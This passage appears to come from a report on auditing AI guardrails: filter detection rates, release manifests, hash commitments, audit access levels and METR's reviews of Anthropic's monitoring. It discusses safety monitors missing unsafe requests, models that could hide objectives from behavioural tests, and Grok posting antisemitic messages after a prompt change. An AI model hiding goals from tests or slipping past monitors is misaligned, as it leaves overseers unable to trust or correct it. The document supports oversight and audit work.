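Some companies already offer attestation for AI services, mainly to protect customers' data. Bicakci describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in an Intel TEE and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. Customers can check the service against this policy. The check would be good evidence of which system prompt was in use, but the policy, as Bicakci describes it, does not list content filters or guardrails that the customer chose.

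Schnabl and colleagues compare their published images and build instructions to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple devices. Outsiders can inspect Private Cloud Compute's software, so they can find out what a measurement refers to. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design in which a server releases decryption keys only to machines whose startup measurements match the expected values. Anthropic called the design a sketch of early research, so it does not show that customers can obtain such attestations.

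The company Attestable is working on zero-knowledge proofs instead. In a blog post that Xia and colleagues cite, it reports proving 53 tokens a second on a 31-billion-parameter model, using one H100 chip. If that rate also held for short outputs, a short filter verdict would take well under a second to prove.

According to noze, the evidence companies can currently show an auditor from production systems is their logs. Microsoft's service is at least a partial exception, but noze's assessment seems fair for guardrails that customers configure themselves. Even the logs may be missing, because Amazon Bedrock records model calls only if the customer turns this on.

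## Why a guardrail that ran may still fail

If the lender's logs for March are complete and hardware has attested every entry, an auditor can be confident that the health filter processed the disputed application before the model read it. But the filter could still have missed something. The log entry "masked 1 passage" would be accurate even if the application mentioned the applicant's illness twice and the filter caught only one mention.

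### What the records look like when a guardrail misses

A chat service receives 100,000 requests in a month, and 200 of them are unsafe. Its guardrail checks every request and catches 54% of the unsafe ones, the rate that Jin and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 3. With N requests, an unsafe share u and a detection rate d, the number of unsafe requests that pass is

N × u × (1 − d) = 100,000 × 0.002 × 0.46 = 92

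For each of those 92 requests, the service has a truthful record that the guardrail ran and found nothing.

The figure of 200 is an assumption. A real service can't easily count its unsafe requests, because it would have to find the ones its guardrail missed. The assumption also affects the share of flags that are wrong. If the guardrail wrongly flags 1% of safe requests, it produces 998 wrong flags and 108 correct ones, so about nine in ten are wrong. On a test set in which half the requests are unsafe, fewer than 2% of the same guardrail's flags would be wrong.

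A missed request also doesn't always lead to harm, because the model may refuse it. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors and found that each caught requests the model would refuse anyway 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as requests it would answer. In the example, suppose the model would refuse 150 of the 200 unsafe requests and answer 50. A guardrail that catches 60% of the first group and 36% of the second catches 90 + 18 = 108, which is still 54% overall. But it has prevented only 18 harmful answers, and 32 have reached users. To measure what the guardrail added, an auditor needs its catch rate on the requests the model would answer.

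### How guardrail products compare

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, who don't sell guardrails, tested 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O* (2026), the broadest recent comparison. They tested checks on user input with 1,100 harmful requests in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones, leaving out borderline cases. The table below shows some of their results, and its last column applies each detection rate to the 200 unsafe requests in the example.

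| Guardrail | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Missed out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 94.9% | 0.0% | 10 |
| IBM Granite Guardian 3.3 | 93.1% | 0.3% | 14 |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 20.3% | 21 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 74.1% | 2.3% | 52 |
| Meta Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 59 |
| Google ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 163 |

A high detection rate can come with many false alarms. Lakera Guard would flag about 20,000 of the service's 99,800 safe requests. Even a result of no false alarms in 300 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%, or about 1,300 false alarms a month.

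A guardrail's settings also affect how many harmful requests it catches. Qwen3Guard labels some requests "controversial", and the strict setting counts these as harmful. Under the loose setting its detection rate falls to 82.3%, so it would miss 35 of the 200 requests instead of 10. An auditor could learn which setting applied from the configuration file, but would need the test results to know how much it affected detection.

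Companies can also use a general language model as a guardrail. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that asking such a model whether a question was harmful worked much better than the specialised products tested. In the newer comparison, the best systems of both kinds were about equally good at screening ordinary requests. The wording of the question made a large difference. Longer instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1% or 89.8%, depending on the version. This is one more reason for an auditor to ask for a hash of the lender's prompts as well as its settings.

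### Why a published rate may not apply

Guardrails can rank very differently on different test sets. In Waibl and colleagues' test, ShieldGemma 2B raised no false alarms but missed most harmful requests. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guardrails, found that the ShieldGemma series wrongly flagged safe material much more often than it missed unsafe material. Both results may be correct, since the two teams used different examples.

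How researchers produce the examples can also distort a score. In an early run, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of the harmful requests, some of which another Mistral model had written. After Waibl and colleagues paraphrased the machine-written requests, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. They think the small model had picked up on statistical traces of the other Mistral model's writing.

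Accuracy also varies by subject. OpenAI's omni-moderation caught 95% of requests about physical harm but only 38% of those about manipulation, a category that includes scams and fraud. If all 200 unsafe requests at a bank's chatbot fell into that category, about 124 would get through, rather than the 52 expected from the overall rate.

Language is another source of error. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) used training data designed to stop a classifier from treating non-Latin script as a sign of danger by itself. An auditor also can't assume that English is always the safest language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages, and 22 of them were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. That study measured the models' own refusals, so separate filters may behave differently.

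A service's error rate can therefore change when it attracts new users, even if its configuration stays the same. None of these comparisons measures how well a filter finds references to illness in loan applications, so the lender would have to test that itself or pay someone to do it.

Some products make this harder by revealing little about their decisions. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which tested 19 guardrails, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, avoided score-based measures because many commercial guardrails don't provide a score or confidence value. Without one, an auditor can't tell whether a passage that got through was just below the filter's threshold or far below it.

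### SAGE: a release permit tied to test results

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proposes a way to connect test results to the system that a company actually runs. Before release, the company draws up a signed file called a release manifest. It contains a hash that covers the model, prompt, tools and routing, along with test results and an expiry date. The system may go live only if all of these conditions hold:

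- the signatures are valid and the manifest has not expired
- no serious finding remains open
- access controls, monitoring, rollback, security review and independent approval are in place
- the measured risk in each area, such as fraud or cyberattacks, is within its limit.

Any material change cancels the permission until the company has tested the system again and obtained new signatures. Under this scheme, the lender couldn't have replaced version 12 with version 13 on 3 March without new test results. The scheme would work less well for a change the lender didn't know about, such as the cloud company retraining the health filter's classifier.

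SAGE combines several detectors, and Eslamimehr calculates how much this can help. Let ε₁, ε₂ and so on be the detectors' miss rates when they fail independently, and γ the chance of a fault that affects them all. The chance that every detector misses is at most

γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × …

If three detectors each miss 10% of cases independently, all three will miss the same case only 0.1% of the time. With a 2% chance of a shared fault, the bound on that rate rises to about 2.1%, and adding more detectors with the same fault cannot bring it below 2%. A shared fault is plausible here because the lender's content safety model and health filter run on the same cloud company's servers.

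In Eslamimehr's experiment, ten GPT, Claude and Gemini models each received 84 cases, and the 840 calls produced 794 responses. Other AI models then tried to score the responses, but only 449 of 1,588 attempts succeeded, covering 375 responses. The eight models with enough scores to compare had averages from 0 to 0.033 on a 0-to-1 scale for harmful assistance.

These scores describe the models, since the signing service, production detectors and rollback system exist only as specifications. The study therefore provides no evidence that SAGE would reduce harm. The samples were also small: Claude Haiku 4.5's score of zero is based on at most 30 scored responses, some of them to harmless requests. Even 30 unsafe requests without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. Eslamimehr concludes that "no benchmark certifies deployment", and warns that evidence from one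 version, prompt or set of tools may not apply to another.

### Tying test results to a configuration

The lender could adopt the most useful part of this scheme without building the rest. It would need a fixed set of test applications and a record of each test run, such as this invented one:

```yaml
run_date: 2028-03-03
config_hash: 9c41...e7
main_model_release: 2028-01-15
classifier_release: 2028-02-20
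test_set_hash: 3fa8...51
health_passages: 400
health_passages_removed: 380
other_passages: 2000
other_passages_removed: 30
tested_by: outside laboratory
```

The configuration hash and the two release dates match those in the lender's record of the disputed loan, so an auditor can connect the test to the decision. In the test, the filter removed 95% of the health passages. If the test passages are a random sample of the ones applicants write, the true rate is probably between about 92% and 97%. The filter also removed 1.5% of the other passages by mistake, which matters to applicants whose explanations it removed.

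The lender should repeat the test whenever it changes the configuration, the main model or the classifier, and also on a schedule, to catch classifier updates that the supplier doesn't announce. A fixed test set can become dated as applicants start to mention new drugs or write in other languages, so the lender should add new cases and report their results separately.

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced AI, treats testing as part of a larger process. It recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. It also recommends that outside parties gather or assess the evidence. The principles concern misuse of the most capable models, but they would suit a lender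 too. A safety configuration mainly supplies the description. Without a stated requirement, such as "no diagnosis or treatment may reach the model", nobody can judge whether 95% is good enough.

Incident data can reveal failures that the test set doesn't cover. If a loan officer notices "chemo" in a filtered application, the lender should record the configuration hash and add a similar case to the tests. A low number of complaints wouldn't show that the filter works well, because applicants rarely see what the model read. Random checks would also find few failures. In the chat service example, a reviewer who read 1,000 of the requests that passed would expect to find about one unsafe one.

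Software might help reviewers choose which cases to read. *CorrectGuard* (2026) estimates whether a guardrail's decision is wrong from only the input and the decision, and is designed to run continuously on live traffic. It helped less with guardrails that were already accurate. It needs separate training for each guardrail, so its estimates could become unreliable after a supplier retrains that guardrail.

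The auditor may be able to check the disputed loan directly instead of relying on an average. The lender's record contains a hash of the filter's output. If the filter replaces each removed passage with a fixed marker, the auditor can take the applicant's copy, mask one passage at a time, and compare the hash of each result with the recorded one. The log lists one masked passage, so an application with ten candidate passages has only ten versions to try. A match would show exactly what the model received, including any remaining reference to chemotherapy.

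### What behavioural tests cannot establish

The tests described so far all judge a system by its output. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such tests cannot support some of the claims regulators care about most, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A test records only what the model does during the test. A model that conceals an objective would leave the same record as a model without one, so passing more tests of the same kind doesn't distinguish the two.

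One group of researchers calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't justify inferring the claim from the check's result. A fragile claim may still be true. The researchers then compared 21 laws, codes and other frameworks with the access that outside evaluators usually have, and found that, for each one, at least one claim couldn't be checked with that access.

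This second part of the argument is weaker because it depends on an interpretation of the laws. In the worked example, California's SB-53 explicitly requires developers to report on their risk assessments and on serious incidents. Seth and Sankarapu derive the claim that a model has no hidden objective from what they consider the law's implicit assumption. They acknowledge that their classification is partly a matter of judgment, that they checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary texts, and that some regulators may deliberately require a documented process instead of proof of the outcome.

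The point about hidden objectives still holds despite these objections, but it doesn't apply to most claims about guardrails. "This filter removed 380 of 400 health passages", for example, describes observable behaviour on a known set. Seth and Sankarapu themselves consider behavioural evidence enough to support limited claims about robustness and to show that a capability exists. Such evidence can also inform decisions. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* uses tests of a system's safeguards to build an example safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use.

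This reply assumes that the filter treats test applications like real ones. A dishonest lender could recognise the tests and send them to a stricter filter. To prevent this, the outside laboratory could submit test applications through the ordinary website without identifying them to the lender. The auditor could then check that the tests were handled under the same configuration as everyone else's applications.

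The reply also doesn't show that illness never influences a decision. Even if the filter removes every mention of cancer, the model may treat a gap in earnings as a sign of poor health. The laboratory could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the reason for the gap, then compare the decisions. This would show whether the stated reason changed the decision in those pairs, but no number of pairs could rule out an effect in other applications.

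Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to also examine models' internal workings inside a trusted execution environment. They propose a voluntary trial because they accept that these methods are immature. By their classification, an ordinary test of a health filter doesn't need these methods.

### Tuning settings to pass the check

A company that knows the test can adjust its system to pass without protecting anyone better. If the check counts only misses, the lender can set the filter to delete far too much. If the test set is public, the lender can add its exact phrases to a word list. If the auditor reads only the configuration, the lender can switch on a filter that barely works. Companies may also stop improving once they reach the required value, as FedRAMP found with its 30-day minimum.

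Repeated attempts at a test are harder to notice. Suppose a filter catches 93% of health passages overall but must catch at least 95 in a test of 100 to pass. It has about a 29% chance of passing by luck. If the lender can try five different random test sets and show the auditor only the best result, the chance rises to about 82%. The testing laboratory should therefore record every run, including failures, in a log that the lender can't edit.

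As further defences, the laboratory can keep some test cases secret and report false alarms along with misses. Seth and Sankarapu suggest that an independent body set minimum thresholds for their proposed tests, which the company and its evaluator could agree to tighten but not loosen. This would also suit guardrails, because a lender that chooses and pays its tester could otherwise negotiate an easy pass mark.

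Even a modest verified fact limits what a company can do, although none of this removes the incentive to tune for the check. One could argue that a check companies can tune for is worse than no check, because it gives customers false confidence. But without the test record, the lender could describe a filter that caught 60% of health passages in the same words as one that caught 95%. The record lets an applicant point out that the filter missed one passage in twenty, and a supervisor can then ask why the lender considered that acceptable. If the lender later loosens the threshold, the old result will no longer match the configuration hash.

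Tuning a filter to the test can improve protection if the test is varied and partly secret, because building a better filter may be the easiest way to pass. The risk of false confidence depends more on how the lender describes the result than on the tuning. An applicant can use the statement "Version 13 removed 380 of 400 health passages on 3 March", but describing the same test as "independently verified protection of health data" would be misleading.

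## Who gets to inspect the configuration

The applicant can rely on a statement like "Version 13 removed 380 of 400 health passages" only if someone outside the lender has checked the test record and the configuration behind it. EU supervisors can demand such records by law, but a private auditor normally sees only what the company agrees to show. Proposals for AI audits differ considerably on how much access auditors should have.

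### Four kinds of access

| What the auditor can see | What it could reveal about the health filter | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Whether the lender promises to remove health information | Whether the filter exists |
| Query access: the auditor submits test applications and reads the results | Whether mentioning an illness changes the recommendation | Which component caused the result, and which settings applied on 5 March |
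| Configurations and logs | Whether version 13 was active and the filter processed the disputed application | Requests that left no record, and records the lender falsified |
| Staff and internal systems | Who could bypass the filter, and whether some applications take another route | Facts that staff conceal or don't know |

Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024) criticize query access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, partly because it doesn't let auditors study a system's components separately. This is a serious problem for auditing guardrails. Suppose two test loan applications differ only in a mention of cancer, and both get the same recommendation. The filter may have removed the mention, or the model may have ignored it. If the model ignored it, the protection could disappear when the lender changes models. An auditor who could switch off the filter and repeat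 the test would have a better idea which happened.

Casper and colleagues also recommended access to a model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access to material such as documentation, data and details of the deployment. A safety configuration is outside-the-box material. Seth and Sankarapu use a version of this scheme as a scale, with documentation near the bottom and full access to the model's internals near the top. That order suits their question about hidden objectives but works less well for the disputed loan, because an auditor with full access to the internals but no logs still couldn't tell whether the filter had run.

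### The AVERI proposal and its four levels

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. In January 2026, he and colleagues including Casper proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far others can rely on an audit.

| Level | Time and cost | Access most relevant to guardrails | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
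| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries, with safety classifiers switched on or off; an overview of protections | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | All protections, which the auditor can remove and examine; interviews; records of past incidents | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
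| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision; automatic detection of drift | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deployment configurations, tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They considered AAL-1 the best practice at the time and recommended it as a minimum for the most capable AI systems. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become feasible in 2027 with enough investment.

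The levels group quick checks with demanding ones. Inspecting deployment configurations appears by name only at AAL-4, alongside destructive tests of hardware samples. But an auditor could read version 13 of the lender's configuration in an afternoon, so a much less demanding audit could include it. The file would be weaker evidence without the rest of AAL-4, since the lender might hand over a false one, but reading it would still reveal honest mistakes, such as a filter that someone defined but forgot to switch on.

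Brundage and colleagues also warn about audits that examine only a company's best-protected product. Developers often run many versions at once, and versions for particular customers may have different guardrails. An auditor should therefore begin with a list of all deployments and the configuration each uses, and check it against billing records.

Under a proposal for "live certification", each certificate would specify the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the way customers reach the system. A material change to these conditions would suspend or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change. Software could detect changes to the configuration by comparing hashes, but there is no agreed definition of a material change. If every new hash suspended the certificate, a lender that adjusted its filters weekly would rarely have a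 valid one.

### What public safety frameworks commit companies to

Most outsiders can see only public statements. The most detailed of these are often the safety frameworks in which leading AI developers describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

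The median score was 21% in the category that includes deployment measures, such as input and output filters and usage monitoring. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54% in that category. The assessment covered only written commitments, so a company with strong filters and a vague document would have scored badly.

Developers tended to promise to develop protections instead of specifying them, and used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions. Nobody outside a company can check whether it kept a promise to use appropriate filters. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, so a developer can also reduce its legal exposure by promising little.

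Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Outsiders struggle to tell whether a revision was sensible without a log of what changed and why. Configurations with a version history would at least show the change, although the company would still have to explain it. Independent checks inside the companies were also scarce, with seven of the twelve scoring zero for involving internal audit.

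### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* with a fuller internal version. The report describes, among other things, the classifiers that block some actions and how the company monitors its staff's use of its models.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than a careful reader of that version would have concluded.

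This is one case, and readers can't examine the examples themselves, but it is good evidence that access beyond public statements can change an auditor's conclusion about a protection. METR had less than the third kind of access, because Anthropic wrote the internal report and chose what went into it. If METR had sampled the monitoring logs, it might have revised its view again, in either direction.

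Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after its feedback. The terms have since changed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's conclusions, but it can still require some redactions.

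METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how these terms work in practice, though its findings have little bearing on guardrails because it measures how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers.

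METR had much deeper access than in October, yet readers saw a smaller share of the important evidence. This will probably be common, since an auditor with more access sees more that a company wants to protect. Readers then depend more on the auditor's judgment, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. An auditor of the lender should ask for the same right. Disclosing that the lender withheld the filter's threshold, and that the audit's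 conclusion depends on it, would tell the applicant a lot without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

The reviews have also produced public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier report together with an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and listed the differences. If an auditor publishes only the final version, readers can't see how much the company had to correct.

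### Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants all leading AI developers to accept evaluators of this kind. In September 2026 he proposed that embedded teams check whether companies follow their safety practices, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he published in November, outlined legislation that would include embedded evaluators, mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training.

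Gyges (2026) responded to the September proposal in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR lacks independence and staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

Anthropic gave up the veto in its October terms, which addresses part of this criticism. The terms don't address the evaluators' lack of authority, which seems the most serious problem. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor after an unwelcome report, but a company can end a voluntary evaluation. Legislation could fix this by giving evaluators a right to stay and to report to a regulator. A voluntary arrangement can still uncover a lot while the company cooperates, as the October review did.

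For the disputed loan, the model developer's internal evaluators might confirm which release of the model was used on 5 March, but the lender's configuration would be in another company's files.

### Reasons to keep a configuration secret

Companies have reasons to keep their configurations secret. Anthropic's reasons for withholding safety information are that some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

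The first reason is convincing for some settings. Suppose a chat service blocks requests that a classifier scores above 0.80. If the classifier is a public model such as Llama Guard and the service publishes the threshold, an attacker can run the classifier on their own computer, reword a request until it scores 0.79, and then send it once. If the attacker doesn't know which classifier the service uses, each attempt has to go through the service, which can count the failures and close the account. Publishing a list of blocked words would help an attacker even more.

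The risk of helping attackers doesn't justify keeping the whole file secret. An attacker gains little from learning that the service has a filter for violent content, because a few questions would reveal that. Computer security also has a long tradition of designing systems that stay secure even when everything except a key is public. AI classifiers do not meet that standard, since many can be fooled by rewording. A company that refuses to name any of its filters may be protecting its reputation more than its users.

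The lender's case for secrecy is weaker than the chat service's, because few applicants would want to get a mention of cancer past a filter that protects them. The commercial argument has some force, because the system prompt may contain lending criteria that competitors would copy or applicants would exploit.

A company could sensibly publish which filters apply, the version number and the dates of changes, and show the thresholds, word lists and prompts only to an auditor, who would need to be legally bound to keep them confidential. Brundage and colleagues also suggest monitored devices, work on the company's premises, and "clean teams" whose members take no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. A company can also use attestation to prove that it ran a public guardrail around a private agent.

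The auditor's tests need protection too, and Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the company can't watch or influence them.

### Grok's published prompts

xAI chose publication for one part of its configuration. Once it had put Grok's system prompts on GitHub after the May 2025 incident, anyone could see when the published text changed. But nobody outside xAI could verify that the live system used that text, or that no other software added instructions to it. People could ask Grok to repeat its instructions, but this is a weak check because a model may misquote them or hold some back.

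In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. Journalists looked at the published prompts and found that xAI had recently added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI then removed the line. Publishing the prompts was useful because it gave outsiders a dated change to investigate while the story was still developing.

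xAI's own explanation was different. It blamed an update to code "upstream" of the Grok bot, which it said had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. It quoted instructions it held responsible, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Outsiders could not confirm the 16 hours from the published prompts, or determine how much each instruction had contributed. For that they would have needed xAI's deployment records and the full instructions behind each post.

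With those records, an auditor could have sorted Grok's posts by the instructions in force and looked for where the antisemitic ones began. The auditor could also have rerun the same questions, removing one instruction at a time. xAI could have allowed this without publishing anything more.

### Publishing a hash now and the file later

A company that wants to keep its configuration private can still commit to it in public. It publishes a hash that reveals nothing about the file, and later shows an auditor the file that produced it. For version 13, this would work as follows:

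1. On 3 March, the lender's software generates a random value of 32 bytes, which it keeps secret.
2. It joins the random value to the configuration file and calculates a hash of both.
3. The lender publishes this hash, called a commitment, in a public register that records the date.
4. In September, the lender gives the auditor the file and the random value.
5. The auditor repeats the calculation and compares the result with the commitment from March.

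With H for the hash function, the calculation is

commitment = H(random value + configuration file)

If the lender had altered a threshold in August, the result would no longer match. The lender also could not find a different random value that made the altered file match, because with a modern hash function the search would take far longer than anyone could wait.

Without the random value, outsiders could guess the file. Suppose a competitor knows the lender's template and is missing only the on/off settings of eight filters and the health filter's threshold. There are 2^8 = 256 combinations of filters and 101 thresholds from 0.00 to 1.00, so there are 256 × 101 = 25,856 possible files. An ordinary laptop can hash them all in well under a second, and the one that matches the published hash is the lender's configuration. With a 32-byte random value, the competitor would also have to guess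 one of 2^256 values for each file, which is impossible in practice.

The random value also hides repetition. If the lender returned to the settings of version 12 in April, a plain hash would match the earlier one, and anyone could see that the old settings were back. The lender should therefore generate a new random value for every commitment. If it also publishes a commitment every day, whether or not anything has changed, outsiders can't tell when it changed its filters, and the auditor gets a commitment from 5 March itself.

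The lender's log entry for the disputed loan contains a plain hash of the configuration. If the lender gave that entry to the applicant, the applicant could try the same guessing attack, so the applicant's copy should contain the day's commitment instead of the hash.

A dishonest lender could publish two commitments for 5 March, one to version 12 and one to version 13, and later reveal whichever suited it. The register should therefore accept only one commitment per deployment per day, and the auditor should ask the lender to open every commitment for the period. The lender might also claim to have lost an inconvenient random value. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Auditors should treat a lost value similarly, because otherwise a lender could easily avoid an audit by losing it.

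A commitment shows only what the lender declared, so the auditor still has to check that the revealed file matches the hash in the server's record of the application.

### Software checks on cars and slot machines

UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates in vehicles, lets inspectors identify software without making it public. It provides for an identifier called an RXSWIN, which represents the software relevant to a vehicle's approval under a particular regulation, such as the one on steering. An inspector can read the identifier through a standard connection in the car. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions behind each identifier, along with data for checking that nobody has altered them. An authority can audit this register.

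The manufacturer must change the identifier when an update affects the approval, but not normally for a new navigation map. The lender could do something similar by printing a configuration number on each refusal letter and keeping a register of the configurations. As with substantial modifications under the AI Act, someone would have to decide which updates require a new number. A car could also display the right identifier while running altered software, so the regulation requires manufacturers to protect identifiers or software versions from unauthorised changes.

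Gambling regulators rely less on what the machine reports. A laboratory tests a slot machine's program, and the regulator keeps the program's signature, a value calculated from the software, like a hash. GLI-11, a technical standard from the testing company Gaming Laboratories International, requires that an outside party be able to check the software independently. An inspector connects a separate device to the machine or removes the storage that holds the program, then compares the calculated signature with the approved one.

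This is close to what an auditor of guardrails would want, but it requires physical access to the machine. An AI system runs on remote servers, and a server the lender controls could return the expected hash no matter what it was running. Hardware attestation is the nearest equivalent to the inspector's device. Slot machine programs also change much less often than AI filters, so regulators can require approval before each change. If the lender had needed a laboratory's approval for version 13, the filter might have arrived months later.

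Both checks also identify the software without testing whether it works properly. If the laboratory overlooked a fault, every machine on the casino floor would have that fault and still show the correct signature.

### Independence, payment and skill

Inspectors with deep access can abuse it. In the 1990s, Ron Harris, who examined gambling software for Nevada's regulator, used his position to rig slot machines to pay out after a particular sequence of coins. An auditor who knows the lender's word lists and thresholds could sell them or take a job with a competitor. Brundage and colleagues propose contracts that specify what auditors may examine and how they may use it, with liability for breaches.

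A more common danger is that the auditor wants to please the client. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct shares in the company they audit. They would also have audit firms avoid depending on one client for a material part of their income. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues think it may have to be higher for frontier AI because there are so few companies to audit. Auditors of ordinary deployments would have less trouble staying under such a limit, since thousands of lenders, shops and hospitals could be clients.

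The audit fee should not depend on the result, but even a fixed fee leaves the auditor hoping to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, pools of money run by regulators, industry levies and business customers as alternative sources of payment. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence about which works best.

Some of the best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared factories that chose and paid their own auditors with factories whose auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central pool and subject to repeat checks. Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The new system made the reports much more truthful,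 and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much the change in payment alone contributed. AI audits may also be harder to repeat than smoke measurements, although rereading a configuration and recalculating its hash would be easier.

An assessor that refuses payment can still depend on the developer. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no money from Anthropic for its November assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, but METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to do the work. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors in this position may feel pressure to soften their findings. Anthropic asks that evaluators not depend on it financially or operationally, which is hard to reconcile fully with having them work in its offices on its equipment. That arrangement protects confidential information, so the better remedy is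 probably a legal right of access.

Skilled auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time employees assessing the safety of frontier AI. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Checking a lender's configuration takes less specialised knowledge than looking for dangerous capabilities in a new model, so existing IT auditors could probably learn to do it. They would need to know each product's quirks, such as Microsoft Foundry's misleading description of its "Low" threshold. An accreditation body could test this knowledge by giving audit firms configurations and logs with planted faults and publishing how many each firm found.
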